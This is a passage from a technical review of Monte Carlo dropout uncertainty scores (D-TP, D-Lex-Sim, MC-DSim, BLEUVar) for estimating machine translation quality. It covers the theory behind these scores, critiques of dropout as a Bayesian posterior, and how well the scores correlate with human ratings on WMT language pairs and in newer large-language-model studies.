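D-TP averages log-probabilities, whereas the Bayesian integral averages probabilities. *Wat zei je?* (Xiao, Gomez and Gal, 2020) follows the integral, taking the logarithm of the mean probability over masks. If two runs give an output log-probabilities of −1 and −9, the mean of the logs is −5. The probabilities are about 0.37 and 0.0001, so their mean is 0.18 and the log of that mean is −1.7.

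One bad run therefore lowers D-TP much more than it lowers the log of the mean, which stays high if any run is good. If another output had −1.7 in both runs, the two outputs would have the same log of the mean, but D-TP would be −1.7 for the stable one and −5 for the other. Xiao and colleagues' version is closer to the theory, but D-TP seems the more useful warning because disagreement between runs lowers it.

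The two scores also correct for length differently. D-TP uses a per-token average, while Xiao and colleagues divide by ((5 + T)/6) to the power 0.6, where T is the number of tokens. For 25 tokens, the divisor is about 2.6 rather than 25, so their score is still lower for long outputs than for short ones with equally probable tokens.

### Comparing newly decoded outputs

The other option is to decode a new translation under each mask and compare the texts. **D-Lex-Sim** is the average lexical similarity over all pairs of these outputs. If three outputs have pair similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8. The formula printed by Fomicheva and colleagues gives 1.6 because it adds up each pair in both orders, for a total of 4.8, but divides by the number of pairs counted once, which is 3. This doubles every sentence's score, so the rankings don't change.

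They measure similarity with Meteor, a metric for comparing a translation with a reference. Meteor matches identical words and, for languages where it has the resources, word stems and synonyms.

The Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika shows how the score behaves. Fomicheva and colleagues print four dropout outputs for it and four for the well-translated sentence about a split between viewpoints. A simpler measure than Meteor is enough to show the difference: the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them.

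| Average word overlap | Lake Tanganyika sentence | Viewpoints sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Between pairs of dropout outputs | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Between dropout outputs and the original output | 0.39 | 0.92 |

Both averages clearly separate the bad translation from the good one. However, the first figure for the Tanganyika sentence depends heavily on the run that produced the chicken and the coffin, which shares almost no words with the other runs. Excluding that run raises the figure from 0.24 to 0.42. Scores from a handful of runs are noisy, which is a reason to use at least ten.

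#### MC-DSim

The second row of the table is **MC-DSim**, which Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) used in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* to look for hallucinated translations. They decoded ten outputs with dropout and averaged the Meteor similarity of each to the original translation. A high value means agreement, because the formula averages similarity even though the name stands for dissimilarity.

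MC-DSim compares the dropout runs with the translation the user will read, while D-Lex-Sim compares the runs with each other. Suppose all ten runs produce the same translation, but it is very different from the original output. D-Lex-Sim would be at its maximum and MC-DSim would be low. In the Tanganyika example, MC-DSim is the higher of the two, probably because each run departs from the original output in a different way, so the runs differ more from each other than from the original.

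#### BLEUVar

**BLEUVar** measures how much the outputs from repeated dropout runs disagree. Xiao and colleagues based it on the variance of a number, which equals half the average squared difference between two random draws. Because sentences can't be subtracted, they use 1 minus BLEU as the distance between two outputs. BLEUVar is the sum of the squared distances over all pairs of outputs, so a high value means disagreement. If three pairs have BLEU scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average squared distance is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.05, while BLEUVar uses the sum, 0.14.

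Squaring the distances gives more weight to large disagreements. Suppose three of four outputs are identical and the fourth has nothing in common with them. Half the pairs then have similarity 1 and half have 0, so the average similarity and the average squared distance are both 0.5. If every pair instead has similarity 0.5, the average similarity is still 0.5, but the average squared distance is 0.25. BLEUVar would treat the sentence with one stray output as much more suspect, while D-Lex-Sim would rank the two equally. It is unclear which is right, because a stray output may result from a real weakness or just an unlucky dropout mask.

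Xiao and colleagues also use dropout to choose the translation. Sentences can't be averaged, so they return the dropout output that disagrees least with the others. They define BLEUVar by comparing two outputs drawn from the same masked network, but they compute it by comparing the beam-search outputs of different masked networks. The computed version is better suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty because the differences come only from the masks.

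### Knowledge uncertainty for whole sentences

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) considered these scores ad hoc and derived measures from information theory instead. They extended the entropy calculation from the Canberra example to whole outputs. Subtracting data uncertainty (their term for the aleatoric part) from total uncertainty again leaves the epistemic part, which they call knowledge uncertainty. Their framework covers any collection of networks, whether from dropout masks or separate training runs.

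A program can go through every option for a one-word answer, but not for a sentence. A vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L outputs of length L, so 30,000 tokens and 20 positions allow more than 10^89 outputs, and each would need its own pass through the network. The program must therefore estimate the entropies from a sample.

The simplest way to estimate total uncertainty is to sample outputs from the average distribution, divide each output's negative log-probability by its length, and average the results. Another way is to use the entropy of the full token distribution at each step. This estimate should be steadier with few samples, but it is less sensitive to which outputs were sampled.

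Knowledge uncertainty is harder to estimate because a correct estimate requires separate samples from each network. Reusing samples from the average distribution takes less computation, but the resulting estimate does not converge to the true value even with unlimited samples. Malinin and Gales therefore introduced a different measure of disagreement, reverse mutual information. It can be estimated from those same samples, and the estimate converges to the exact value.

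For a single output, this estimate is the log of the mean probability minus the mean of the logs, divided by the length. In the example with runs at −1 and −9, the difference before division is −1.7 − (−5), or 3.3. The gap between the score of Xiao and colleagues and the unnormalised form of D-TP is therefore a rough estimate of disagreement, and computing it requires rescoring only one translation. However, one output is a very small sample, and a beam-search output is not a random draw. Malinin and Gales use all the outputs that beam search keeps and weight them by their probabilities.

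There are two ways to average over networks. Suppose an output has two tokens, and one network gives each token a probability of 0.9 while another gives each 0.1. Multiplying within each network and then averaging gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. Averaging at each token and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Only the first method fits the definitions for whole sentences, because it assumes that one network produced the entire output.

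### Does dropout approximate a posterior?

These scores are based on treating the masked networks as samples from an approximate posterior. Critics have challenged that premise in several ways, and some of their objections matter more than others for ranking translations.

#### The shape of the distribution

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that the method is essentially non-Bayesian. They tested it on a regression problem with ten weights, where they knew the true weights and could compute the exact posterior. Ten weights allow 2¹⁰ masks, so the dropout distribution consists of 1,024 separate points. None of these points matched the true weights, so the distribution gave the true weights zero probability. Normal distributions fitted to the same data gave the true weights a positive density.

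The zero is less damaging than it sounds, because an ensemble of five separately trained networks is also a finite set of points and would fail the same test. Yet Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, cite evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well on many tasks. Le Folgoc and colleagues' stronger objection is that every point is the fitted set of weights with some entries set to zero, whatever the shape of the true posterior. The spread between runs may therefore have little to do with the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

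The derivation also has a technical gap. The KL divergence between the dropout distribution and the usual prior is infinite, because the dropout distribution consists of separate points and the prior is continuous. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, avoids this by replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution, but notes that the result diverges as the width goes to zero. *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) proposes a modified divergence and shows that such workarounds lead to it in the limit. Ghahramani also co-authored the original argument. The modified divergence leaves the procedure unchanged, but the procedure loses its standard variational justification.

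#### The dropout rate and the amount of data

The spread between runs depends on the dropout rate, which the user chooses. At a rate of zero all runs are identical, and at very high rates the network hardly functions. *Deep Insights* reports that for a network of fixed size, lower rates give less uncertainty. People often choose the rate for other reasons, such as accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tested a grid of rates, found that accuracy peaked between 8% and 18%, and used 12.5%. The most accurate rate does not necessarily give the right amount of spread.

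A true posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. If all values of a coin's chance of heads are equally likely beforehand, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.18 after 3 heads in 4 tosses and 0.007 after 3,000 heads in 4,000. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the spread of predictions across dropout masks does not narrow in this way. Copying the whole training set a thousand times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread stay the same too. Osband had warned of the "dangers of dropout" in a 2016 note.

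The proof keeps the penalty on large weights fixed, but in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation this penalty shrinks as the amount of data grows. Even if the penalty shrinks, a fixed dropout rate still removes the same share of units.

Gal's reply in *Deep Insights* is to fit the dropout rate along with the weights. For linear regression, Gal proves that the best rate then goes to zero with unlimited data, so the distribution collapses to a single point, as a posterior should. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) introduced a method that learns the rate during training, which avoids a compute-intensive search. But fitting the rate does not always work. In one of Gal's experiments, the rates that did best on the variational objective also predicted new data best under two assumed noise levels, but not under a third. Gal's reply also doesn't apply to the translation systems of Fomicheva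 and colleagues, who kept the rate at 0.3.

#### Inputs far from the training data

The most practical objection is that the spread may not grow where the network lacks data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and of a Bayesian neural network widened inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's uncertainty was nearly the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional test, the dropout network also made large errors in the region without data, and its spread did not increase there. For some networks with a single hidden layer, this failure is mathematically unavoidable, because no dropout distribution can both fit two clusters of data confidently and be less certain between them.

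This conflicts with the Mauna Loa demonstration, where the spread did grow. Network size may explain some of the difference. Gal and Ghahramani used four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, whereas Djupskås and colleagues used two layers of 32 units for the curves and 124 for the two-dimensional test, and *Deep Insights* says that larger networks give more uncertainty far from the data. Translation systems are far larger than any of these networks, so the toy results are weak evidence about them. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would take further experiments. They found that combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points produced a more sensible pattern, but this requires training several networks.

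#### Ranking without a posterior

A score can rank outputs well without coming from a true posterior, as long as it is worse on average for bad outputs. This makes the duplicated training set much less of a problem, because all the translations we want to rank come from the same system with the same training data. Making the spread too wide by the same amount for every sentence doesn't change the ranking either, but it would be a serious problem if the spread were equally wide for familiar and unfamiliar sentences, because the score could not distinguish them.

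Dropout training directly reduces disagreement between masks on the training examples, which is another reason, independent of Bayesian theory, to expect less spread on familiar inputs. For squared error, the average loss over masks is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. *Deep Insights* derives this form for linear regression. If the target is 1 and half the masks predict 0.8 and half 1.2, the average prediction is correct but the average loss is 0.04, all of it from disagreement. The link is even closer for translation, where the training loss per token for a sentence, in its basic form and averaged over masks, is D-TP with the sign reversed. Training therefore raises D-TP for the translations in the training data, and new translations that resemble them will tend to have a high D-TP too.

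This argument implies that training does nothing to lower disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, but disagreement there could still be low. Researchers therefore have to measure whether dropout scores follow quality. Fomicheva and colleagues found that D-TP correlated with human ratings better than sentence probability did in all six of their language pairs.

### Where the scores must fail

Some failures come from the formulas themselves, whether or not the theory is sound. Scores that compare texts depend on the similarity measure, and word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. The table gives simple overlap scores for invented pairs of texts.

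| Output from one run | Output from another run | Same meaning? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor arrived late | The physician was delayed | Nearly | 0.14 |
| The patient should take the drug daily | The patient should not take the drug daily | No | 0.86 |
| The patient should take 5 mg daily | The patient should take 50 mg daily | No | 0.75 |

Meteor's synonym matching would raise the first figure but not lower the other two. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent wordings make disagreement between sentences hard to measure. Fomicheva and colleagues think this effect can be useful, because a sentence with many possible translations may be ambiguous or complex and so harder to translate. That may hold on average, but a simple sentence with several good translations still gets an undeservedly low score. Guerreiro and colleagues mention BERTScore, which compares words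 using learned numerical representations, as a possible replacement for Meteor. It should help with paraphrases, though changing a single digit may still have little effect on the score.

D-TP doesn't require comparing texts, but like sentence probability, it works poorly when a single word is wrong or when a sentence has several good wordings. Averaging over dropout masks reveals a wrong word only if that word's probability drops sharply under some of the masks.

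None of these scores can detect an error that appears under every mask. In the Tanganyika example, the original translation and three of the four dropout outputs contain the word "silver", although the Estonian sentence doesn't mention silver. The two most similar dropout outputs have a word overlap of 0.67, and both are nonsense. The average overlap is low enough to flag the translation only because other parts of the sentence changed between runs. If the whole mistake had been as stable as "silver", agreement would have been high. All the masked networks share the same weights and training data, so a falsehood the model learned thoroughly from that data will probably appear in every run.

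Decoding can also hide uncertainty. If every masked network gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4, beam search returns Sydney every time, so the outputs agree perfectly. D-TP would at least reflect the probability of only 0.6.

### What the scores cost

Rescoring takes much less computation than decoding. A modern translation network can process all the tokens of a known translation in a single pass, so D-TP with ten masks takes ten passes after the original translation. Decoding produces one token at a time, so generating ten new 25-token translations takes 250 steps, and with a beam of five, each step extends five partial translations. *Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation* also notes that decoding with dropout is very slow for this reason.

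Gal and Ghahramani observe that the passes can run in parallel, so the user waits no longer than for a single pass. This requires enough hardware, and the total computation still grows with the number of masks. The 25 steps of each translation still run in sequence.

Comparing the outputs takes less computation than generating them. D-Lex-Sim needs 45 comparisons for ten outputs and 435 for thirty, while MC-DSim needs ten and thirty. Fomicheva and colleagues gained little from more than ten runs, and using ten instead of thirty cuts decoding by two thirds and D-Lex-Sim's comparisons by about nine tenths.

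The main alternative to Monte Carlo dropout is an ensemble of networks, which takes more computation and storage because each network is trained and stored separately. Fathullah and colleagues reduce the computation needed to use an ensemble by training one network to imitate it. For each token in the vocabulary, this network predicts the mean and spread of the ensemble's logits. A program can then draw many sets of logits from a single pass and still separate knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty. However, this method still requires training an ensemble first, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs no further training if a system was trained with dropout and its weights are available.

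## Correlation with human ratings of translations

The theory does not show whether these scores track translation quality, so researchers have compared them with human ratings. The main comparison comes from Fomicheva and colleagues, who built a new dataset because earlier ones had only a few hundred rated sentences per language pair and often relied on translation systems that outsiders could not run. They released their own translation systems with the dataset.

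### Six language pairs from Wikipedia

They had their systems translate 10,000 Wikipedia sentences of 50 to 150 characters for each of six language pairs. For English-German and English-Chinese, the pairs with the most training data, they chose sentences that shared few words with that data, to get enough bad translations to test on.

For each language pair, the researchers used 7,000 sentences to train supervised systems, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing, and kept 1,000 in reserve. Three professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. If the ratings spanned more than 30 points, the researchers replaced the most divergent one with another translator's rating, and repeated this until the ratings were close enough. The development and test sentences got three more ratings from a second company. To make strict and lenient raters count equally, the researchers subtracted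 each rater's mean and divided by that rater's standard deviation before averaging.

| Language pair | Training data (sentence pairs) | Mean rating | Middle half of ratings | Average gap between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala-English | 647,000 | 51.4 | 26.0 to 77.7 | 13.4 |
| Nepali-English | 564,000 | 37.7 | 23.3 to 49.0 | 11.5 |
| Estonian-English | 880,000 | 64.4 | 40.5 to 89.3 | 13.8 |
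| Romanian-English | 3.9 million | 68.8 | 50.1 to 92.3 | 10.7 |
| English-German | 23.7 million | 84.8 | 80.7 to 92.7 | 13.7 |
| English-Chinese | 22.6 million | 67.0 | 58.7 to 79.0 | 12.1 |

### How well each score did

Fomicheva and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between each score and the standardised ratings. The dropout scores came from 30 runs at a dropout rate of 0.3. For comparison, they trained two supervised systems, PredEst and BERT-BiRNN, on the rated sentences. PredEst first learns to predict words in translated text, while BERT-BiRNN starts from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. A positive number in the table always means that the score correlates with the ratings in the expected direction.

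| Score | Sinhala | Nepali | Estonian | Romanian | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability (TP) | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Mean softmax entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Spread of log-probabilities (Sent-Std) | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
| Dropout-averaged probability (D-TP) | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
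| D-Var | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| D-Lex-Sim | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
| PredEst (supervised) | 0.374 | 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.685 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
| BERT-BiRNN (supervised) | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

With 1,000 sentences, the margin of error is about 0.04 for a correlation of 0.6 and about 0.06 for a correlation of 0.2. Smaller differences between two scores' correlations can still be real, because both scores are tested on the same sentences and ratings. Fomicheva and colleagues used the Hotelling-Williams test, which accounts for this overlap, and counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.05.

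D-TP correlates better with human ratings than sentence probability does on all six language pairs. The gain is 0.156 for Estonian, the pair used in all of the paper's follow-up experiments, but only 0.046 to 0.076 for the other five. D-Lex-Sim does best on Sinhala and Nepali, the pairs with the least training data. D-Var does worse than sentence probability on all six pairs.

Entropy and spread each correlate better with the ratings than sentence probability does on some language pairs and worse on others. Averaged over the six pairs, the correlations are 0.40 for entropy, 0.42 for spread and 0.41 for sentence probability. Fomicheva and colleagues also tried the network's attention weights, which show how strongly it links each output token to each source token. The average entropy of these weights never correlated above 0.39 with the ratings. Using only the best set of weights raised the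 correlation to 0.64 for Romanian, but identifying that set requires rated translations.

BERT-BiRNN has the highest average correlation, 0.51, but D-TP is close at 0.49 and was not trained on any ratings. The better of D-TP and D-Lex-Sim is ahead of BERT-BiRNN on Sinhala, Nepali and, barely, Estonian. It is slightly behind on German and clearly behind on Romanian and Chinese.

#### The same scores on other sentences

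Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, recomputed several of these scores on the 1,000 development sentences for each pair.

| Score | Sinhala | Nepali | Estonian | Romanian | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.487 | 0.648 | 0.206 | 0.258 |
| D-TP | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.620 | 0.696 | 0.216 | 0.298 |
| D-Lex-Sim | 0.445 | 0.462 | 0.517 | 0.625 | 0.176 | 0.261 |

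D-TP again beats sentence probability on every pair, by 0.13 for Estonian and by 0.01 to 0.05 for the rest. But D-Lex-Sim now scores below D-TP on every pair and below sentence probability on Nepali. Harder sentences are unlikely to explain this, because sentence probability did about as well as before or better. Wang and colleagues may have used a different number of dropout runs or a different Meteor setup. The advantage of D-TP looks real but usually small, and we should doubt that D-Lex-Sim is the better choice for languages with little training data.

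### Why English-German is so low

Every score, including the supervised ones, correlates weakly with human ratings on English-German. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this mainly to the narrow range of translation quality. Although they had looked for difficult sentences, most of the German translations were good, and the middle half of the ratings spans only 12 points, compared with 42 for Romanian.

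A narrow range of human ratings lowers a score's correlation with them, even if the score is just as accurate. Suppose we test a score on two translations at each of four quality levels, and at each level the score is 20 points too high for one translation and 20 points too low for the other. Because these errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation is the square root of the share of the score's variance that comes from the ratings.

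| Ratings in the test set | Variance of ratings | Variance of errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 500 | 400 | √(500/900) = 0.75 |
| 80, 84, 88, 92 | 20 | 400 | √(20/420) = 0.22 |

These invented figures are close to the real ones for D-TP, which are 0.69 on Romanian and 0.26 on German. So the German result shows that the score is little help in sorting translations that are nearly all good, but not that the score is less accurate for German.

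Noise in the ratings adds to the problem. Two raters of the same German translation differed by 13.7 points on average, while the middle half of the scores spanned only 12 points. Standardising and averaging six ratings removes much of this noise, but not all.

Range does not explain all the differences in the table, however. Sinhala has the widest middle half, at 52 points, yet sentence probability has a correlation of only 0.40 there, compared with 0.65 for Romanian. Nepali and Chinese have fairly similar ranges, 26 and 20 points, but D-TP reaches 0.56 on Nepali and 0.32 on Chinese. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the Sinhala and Nepali translation systems, which were large networks trained on little data, may have overfitted and so produced less informative probabilities, but they did not test this on those languages.

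### Trained estimators pull ahead

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition in which teams estimate the quality of the same translations. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2020) reports on the round that used the six language pairs plus Russian-English. *BERGAMOT-LATTE Submissions for the WMT20 Quality Estimation Shared Task* (2020) describes an entry that used internal scores to predict quality without supervision. Its correlations match those in the original study's table to three decimal places, with D-Lex-Sim for Sinhala and Nepali and D-TP for the rest. The competition's baseline, PredEst, had essentially the same results as before, so we can compare the other entries directly with the earlier figures.

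| Entry | Sinhala | Nepali | Estonian | Romanian | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout scores, no ratings used | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Bergamot, regression on internal scores | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| IST and Unbabel, pre-trained network plus internal scores | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| TransQuest, pre-trained network | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

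The winner was TransQuest, which Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov (2020) present in *TransQuest at WMT2020*. It starts from XLM-R, a large network already trained on text in many languages, and trains it further on the rated translations. It uses no information from inside the translation system. Its correlation with human ratings averaged 0.72 over the six pairs, against 0.50 for the dropout scores. Within the year, therefore, the original study's claim that unsupervised scores rival the best supervised ones no longer held.

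TransQuest doubled D-TP's correlation on the same German sentences, so the narrow range of quality did not prevent a higher correlation. Fomicheva and colleagues had suggested that the differences in German quality might be too subtle for any of their methods.

Specia and colleagues credit the large pre-trained networks for most of this progress. They also note that most teams combined several models with more than 500 million parameters, which may be impractical. They suggest that internal scores might balance accuracy and computation better when the translation system is accessible. That seems fair for D-TP but less clear for D-Lex-Sim, which takes much more computation.

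### Internal scores as extra features

Trained estimators can also use the translation system's own scores as inputs. The simplest example is the Bergamot entry, which fed scores from the output probabilities, the dropout runs and the attention weights into a regression model trained on the ratings. For German, this reached a correlation of 0.48, while no single score in the original study had passed 0.27. The translation system evidently holds more information about German quality than any single score captures, but extracting it required rated examples.

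Internal scores were also more competitive at predicting how much an editor would change a translation. WMT measured this separately, for German and Chinese, as the number of edits relative to the translation's length. On German, Bergamot reached 0.61 and the IST and Unbabel system 0.63, while TransQuest reached 0.50. On Chinese, all three scored between 0.61 and 0.65. It isn't obvious why internal scores should help more with editing than with ratings.

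None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the features, because the entries also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test using a single TransQuest model. They combined its internal summary of the source and translation with groups of uncertainty scores, and trained the model to predict the rating from the summary and scores together.

| Model, WMT 2020 test set | Sinhala | Nepali | Estonian | Romanian | German | Chinese |
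|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransQuest, single model | 0.621 | 0.764 | 0.739 | 0.881 | 0.377 | 0.472 |
| With the best single group of scores | 0.661 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.895 | 0.477 | 0.497 |
| With several groups | 0.668 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.899 | 0.509 | 0.524 |

The average rises from 0.64 to 0.70, with the largest gain on German, but only part of this success comes from the scores considered so far. Wang and colleagues tried 24 groups of scores and chose the best for each language pair on the development set. A dropout group was best for Nepali and German. For the other four pairs, the best groups came from altering the source sentence and translating it again, or from hiding words of the source and using XLM-R to predict them.

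The group containing D-TP had the highest correlation on its own for five of the six pairs, but it was never the best addition. Wang and colleagues explain that a pre-trained network may already have captured the information in such a score. A score with a weaker correlation can add more if it contributes new information.

Training was also unstable. Adding some groups of scores cut the development correlation on German from 0.44 to about 0.14. The scores themselves are unlikely to have caused this drop, since a network can learn to ignore a useless input. If single training runs vary this much, some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

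The next year's results were less encouraging. Zerva, van Stigt and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Quality Estimation Shared Task*, added seven internal scores, including sentence probability, D-TP and D-Lex-Sim, to an estimator built on a pre-trained translation network. The average correlation over seven language pairs rose only from 0.6821 to 0.6825, with gains for German, Estonian and Sinhala and declines for the other four. The team left the scores out of its other model, based on XLM-R, because the improvement was not significant.

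That XLM-R model may explain the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. Zerva and colleagues first trained it on ratings from earlier WMT evaluations, which covered 30 language pairs in news text, and then on the Wikipedia ratings. It averaged 0.70 on the six original pairs without any internal scores, the same as Wang and colleagues' best model that used them. Zerva and colleagues compared their models on this test set before choosing which to submit, so the figure may be slightly too high. Still, it suggests that more rated data can substitute for access to the translation system. Internal scores probably help most when ratings are scarce, which was the original reason for using them.

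### Tests since 2025

Later studies differ from the original in whose translations they score and what they compare the scores with. Dinh and Niehues used translation models to assign probabilities to English-German translations that other systems had produced for WMT 2022, and compared these scores with human ratings. Their larger model had 1.4 billion parameters. The table also includes CometKiwi, a supervised estimator released in 2022.

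| Score | Best WMT system's output | Worst WMT system's output |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sequence probability | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Mean softmax entropy | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Credit for all dominant tokens | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| CometKiwi (supervised) | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Raw sequence probability barely correlates with the human ratings, but this is weak evidence against sentence probability as a signal, because multiplying token probabilities penalises long sentences. The other three methods, including the supervised one, do much better on the worst system's output than on the best system's. A narrow range of quality in the best system's translations would produce this gap, as it did for German in the original study.

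*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) credits Fomicheva and colleagues with introducing internal signals for estimating translation quality, and tests such signals on single words. Dinh and Niehues also tested single words, which human annotators had labeled "OK" or "BAD". They measured agreement with the Matthews coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no labels in which guessing gives 0. With the larger model, token probability scored 0.14, a score that gives credit to dominant tokens 0.16, and the supervised estimator 0.17. Internal scores come much closer to the supervised estimator on words than on sentences, mostly because the supervised estimator is also poor on words.

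#### Large language models as translators

There is little evidence on translations by large language models. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) come closest to repeating the sentence-probability test in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tower, a family of language models specialised for translation, to assign probabilities to about 1,000 existing English-German translations. Expert translators had marked each error in these translations and its severity. The correlation between Tower's probabilities and the expert ratings was about 0.52 to 0.54, and was barely higher for the larger model than for the smaller one.

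This figure is not comparable with the far lower 0.21 that sentence probability achieved on German in 2020. Wu and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so gives less weight to extreme values. The sentences and the kind of human judgment also differed, and Tower was scoring other systems' translations. A model's probabilities may be better at revealing other systems' errors than its own, because a model generates text to which it assigns high probability.

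Wu and colleagues then trained Tower to make its probabilities track translation quality. They collected 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences from GPT-4o-mini and scored them with a large version of CometKiwi. Training raised the correlation, within each set of 16, between these scores and Tower's log-probabilities for the translations. An additional term in the training loss kept the best translation probable. After training, the 13-billion-parameter model's log-probabilities correlated better with the expert judgments than the standard CometKiwi's scores did. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the view that a good translation model should also be able to evaluate translations. But the improvement came from training on the scores of the large CometKiwi, which had itself been trained on human ratings, so the result is little evidence of how informative the probabilities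 are without such training.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) tests uncertainty scores from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B on the models' own translations into English. Correcting the scores for length improved most of the results. However, the study measures translation quality with automatic metrics such as COMET, not human ratings. An uncertainty score can agree with a metric partly because both have the same errors.

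None of these studies compares dropout scores with human ratings of a large language model's own translations, so it is unknown whether D-TP would still beat sentence probability on them. Large language models are much stronger than the systems of 2020. Their translations into well-resourced languages are probably nearly all good, so correlations may be low for the same reason as for German.

### What one correlation can hide

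A correlation over a whole test set indicates roughly how often a score orders two translations correctly. If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, a score with correlation r would order a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. D-TP, with a correlation of 0.64 on Estonian, would then order 72% of pairs correctly, against 66% for sentence probability. On German, its correlation of 0.26 would give 58%, not much better than chance. These percentages are approximate because real ratings are not normally distributed.

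The correlations are calculated across translations of different sentences, some of which are harder than others. Wang and colleagues computed the share of words in each source sentence that appeared in the translation system's training data. This share does not depend on the translation, yet it correlated with the ratings at 0.42 for Estonian and 0.46 for Romanian. Sentence probability and D-TP may likewise correlate with the ratings partly because they reflect how difficult the source sentence is. A measure of difficulty can help decide which sentences an editor should check, but it does not help choose between two translations of the same sentence.

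Correlation is also unaffected by the scale of a score. The Estonian ratings were standardised, and most lie within a few points of zero. One WMT entry's predictions correlated with them at 0.61 but were off by 66 points on average, presumably because the entry predicted ratings from 0 to 100.

The results also depend on which human judgment is used. Zerva and colleagues compared quality ratings with the amount of editing the same translations needed. On the WMT 2020 test set, the correlation was −0.79 for Romanian but only −0.39 for German and −0.19 for Chinese. The sign is negative because good translations need few edits. For Chinese, a score could therefore correlate well with one of these measures and poorly with the other, and it would be hard to say which result was right.

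Very bad translations can inflate the correlation. Specia and colleagues examined TransQuest's correlation of 0.91 on Romanian and found a group of translations unrelated to the source sentence. They think that any estimator should detect these easily, and that the number of such translations raised the correlation.

Conversely, a score can miss serious errors with little loss of correlation when those errors are rare. Suppose a score correlates at 0.60 with quality ratings that have a standard deviation of 25. We then replace 10 of 1,000 translations with ones rated 60 points below the average, and the score gives them the same range of values as the rest. The score has missed all ten, but the correlation only falls to 0.58.

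## Experiments that change the input, the training or the decoding

The correlation between a score and human ratings depends on several factors, such as how difficult the sentences are, how much quality varies across the test set and how the system was trained. Researchers can separate the effects of some of these factors by changing one thing at a time and recording how the scores change.

### Familiar and unfamiliar sentences

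A useful score should fall when a system translates text unlike its training data. Fomicheva and colleagues tested this on their Estonian-English system. They took familiar sentences from the test portion of the dataset that supplied the system's training text. For unfamiliar ones, they measured how far Wikipedia sentences were from the training data in the network's internal representation and took the 500 most distant.

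| Average score | Familiar sentences | Unfamiliar sentences | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | −0.440 | −0.445 | 0.005 |
| Dropout-averaged probability (D-TP) | −0.592 | −0.685 | 0.093 |

Sentence probability was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar sentences, but D-TP was significantly lower on the unfamiliar ones (p < 0.01). Switching dropout on lowered the average log-probability by 0.15 on familiar sentences and by 0.24 on unfamiliar ones. This fits the idea that training makes the masked networks agree on text like the training data but not on other text.

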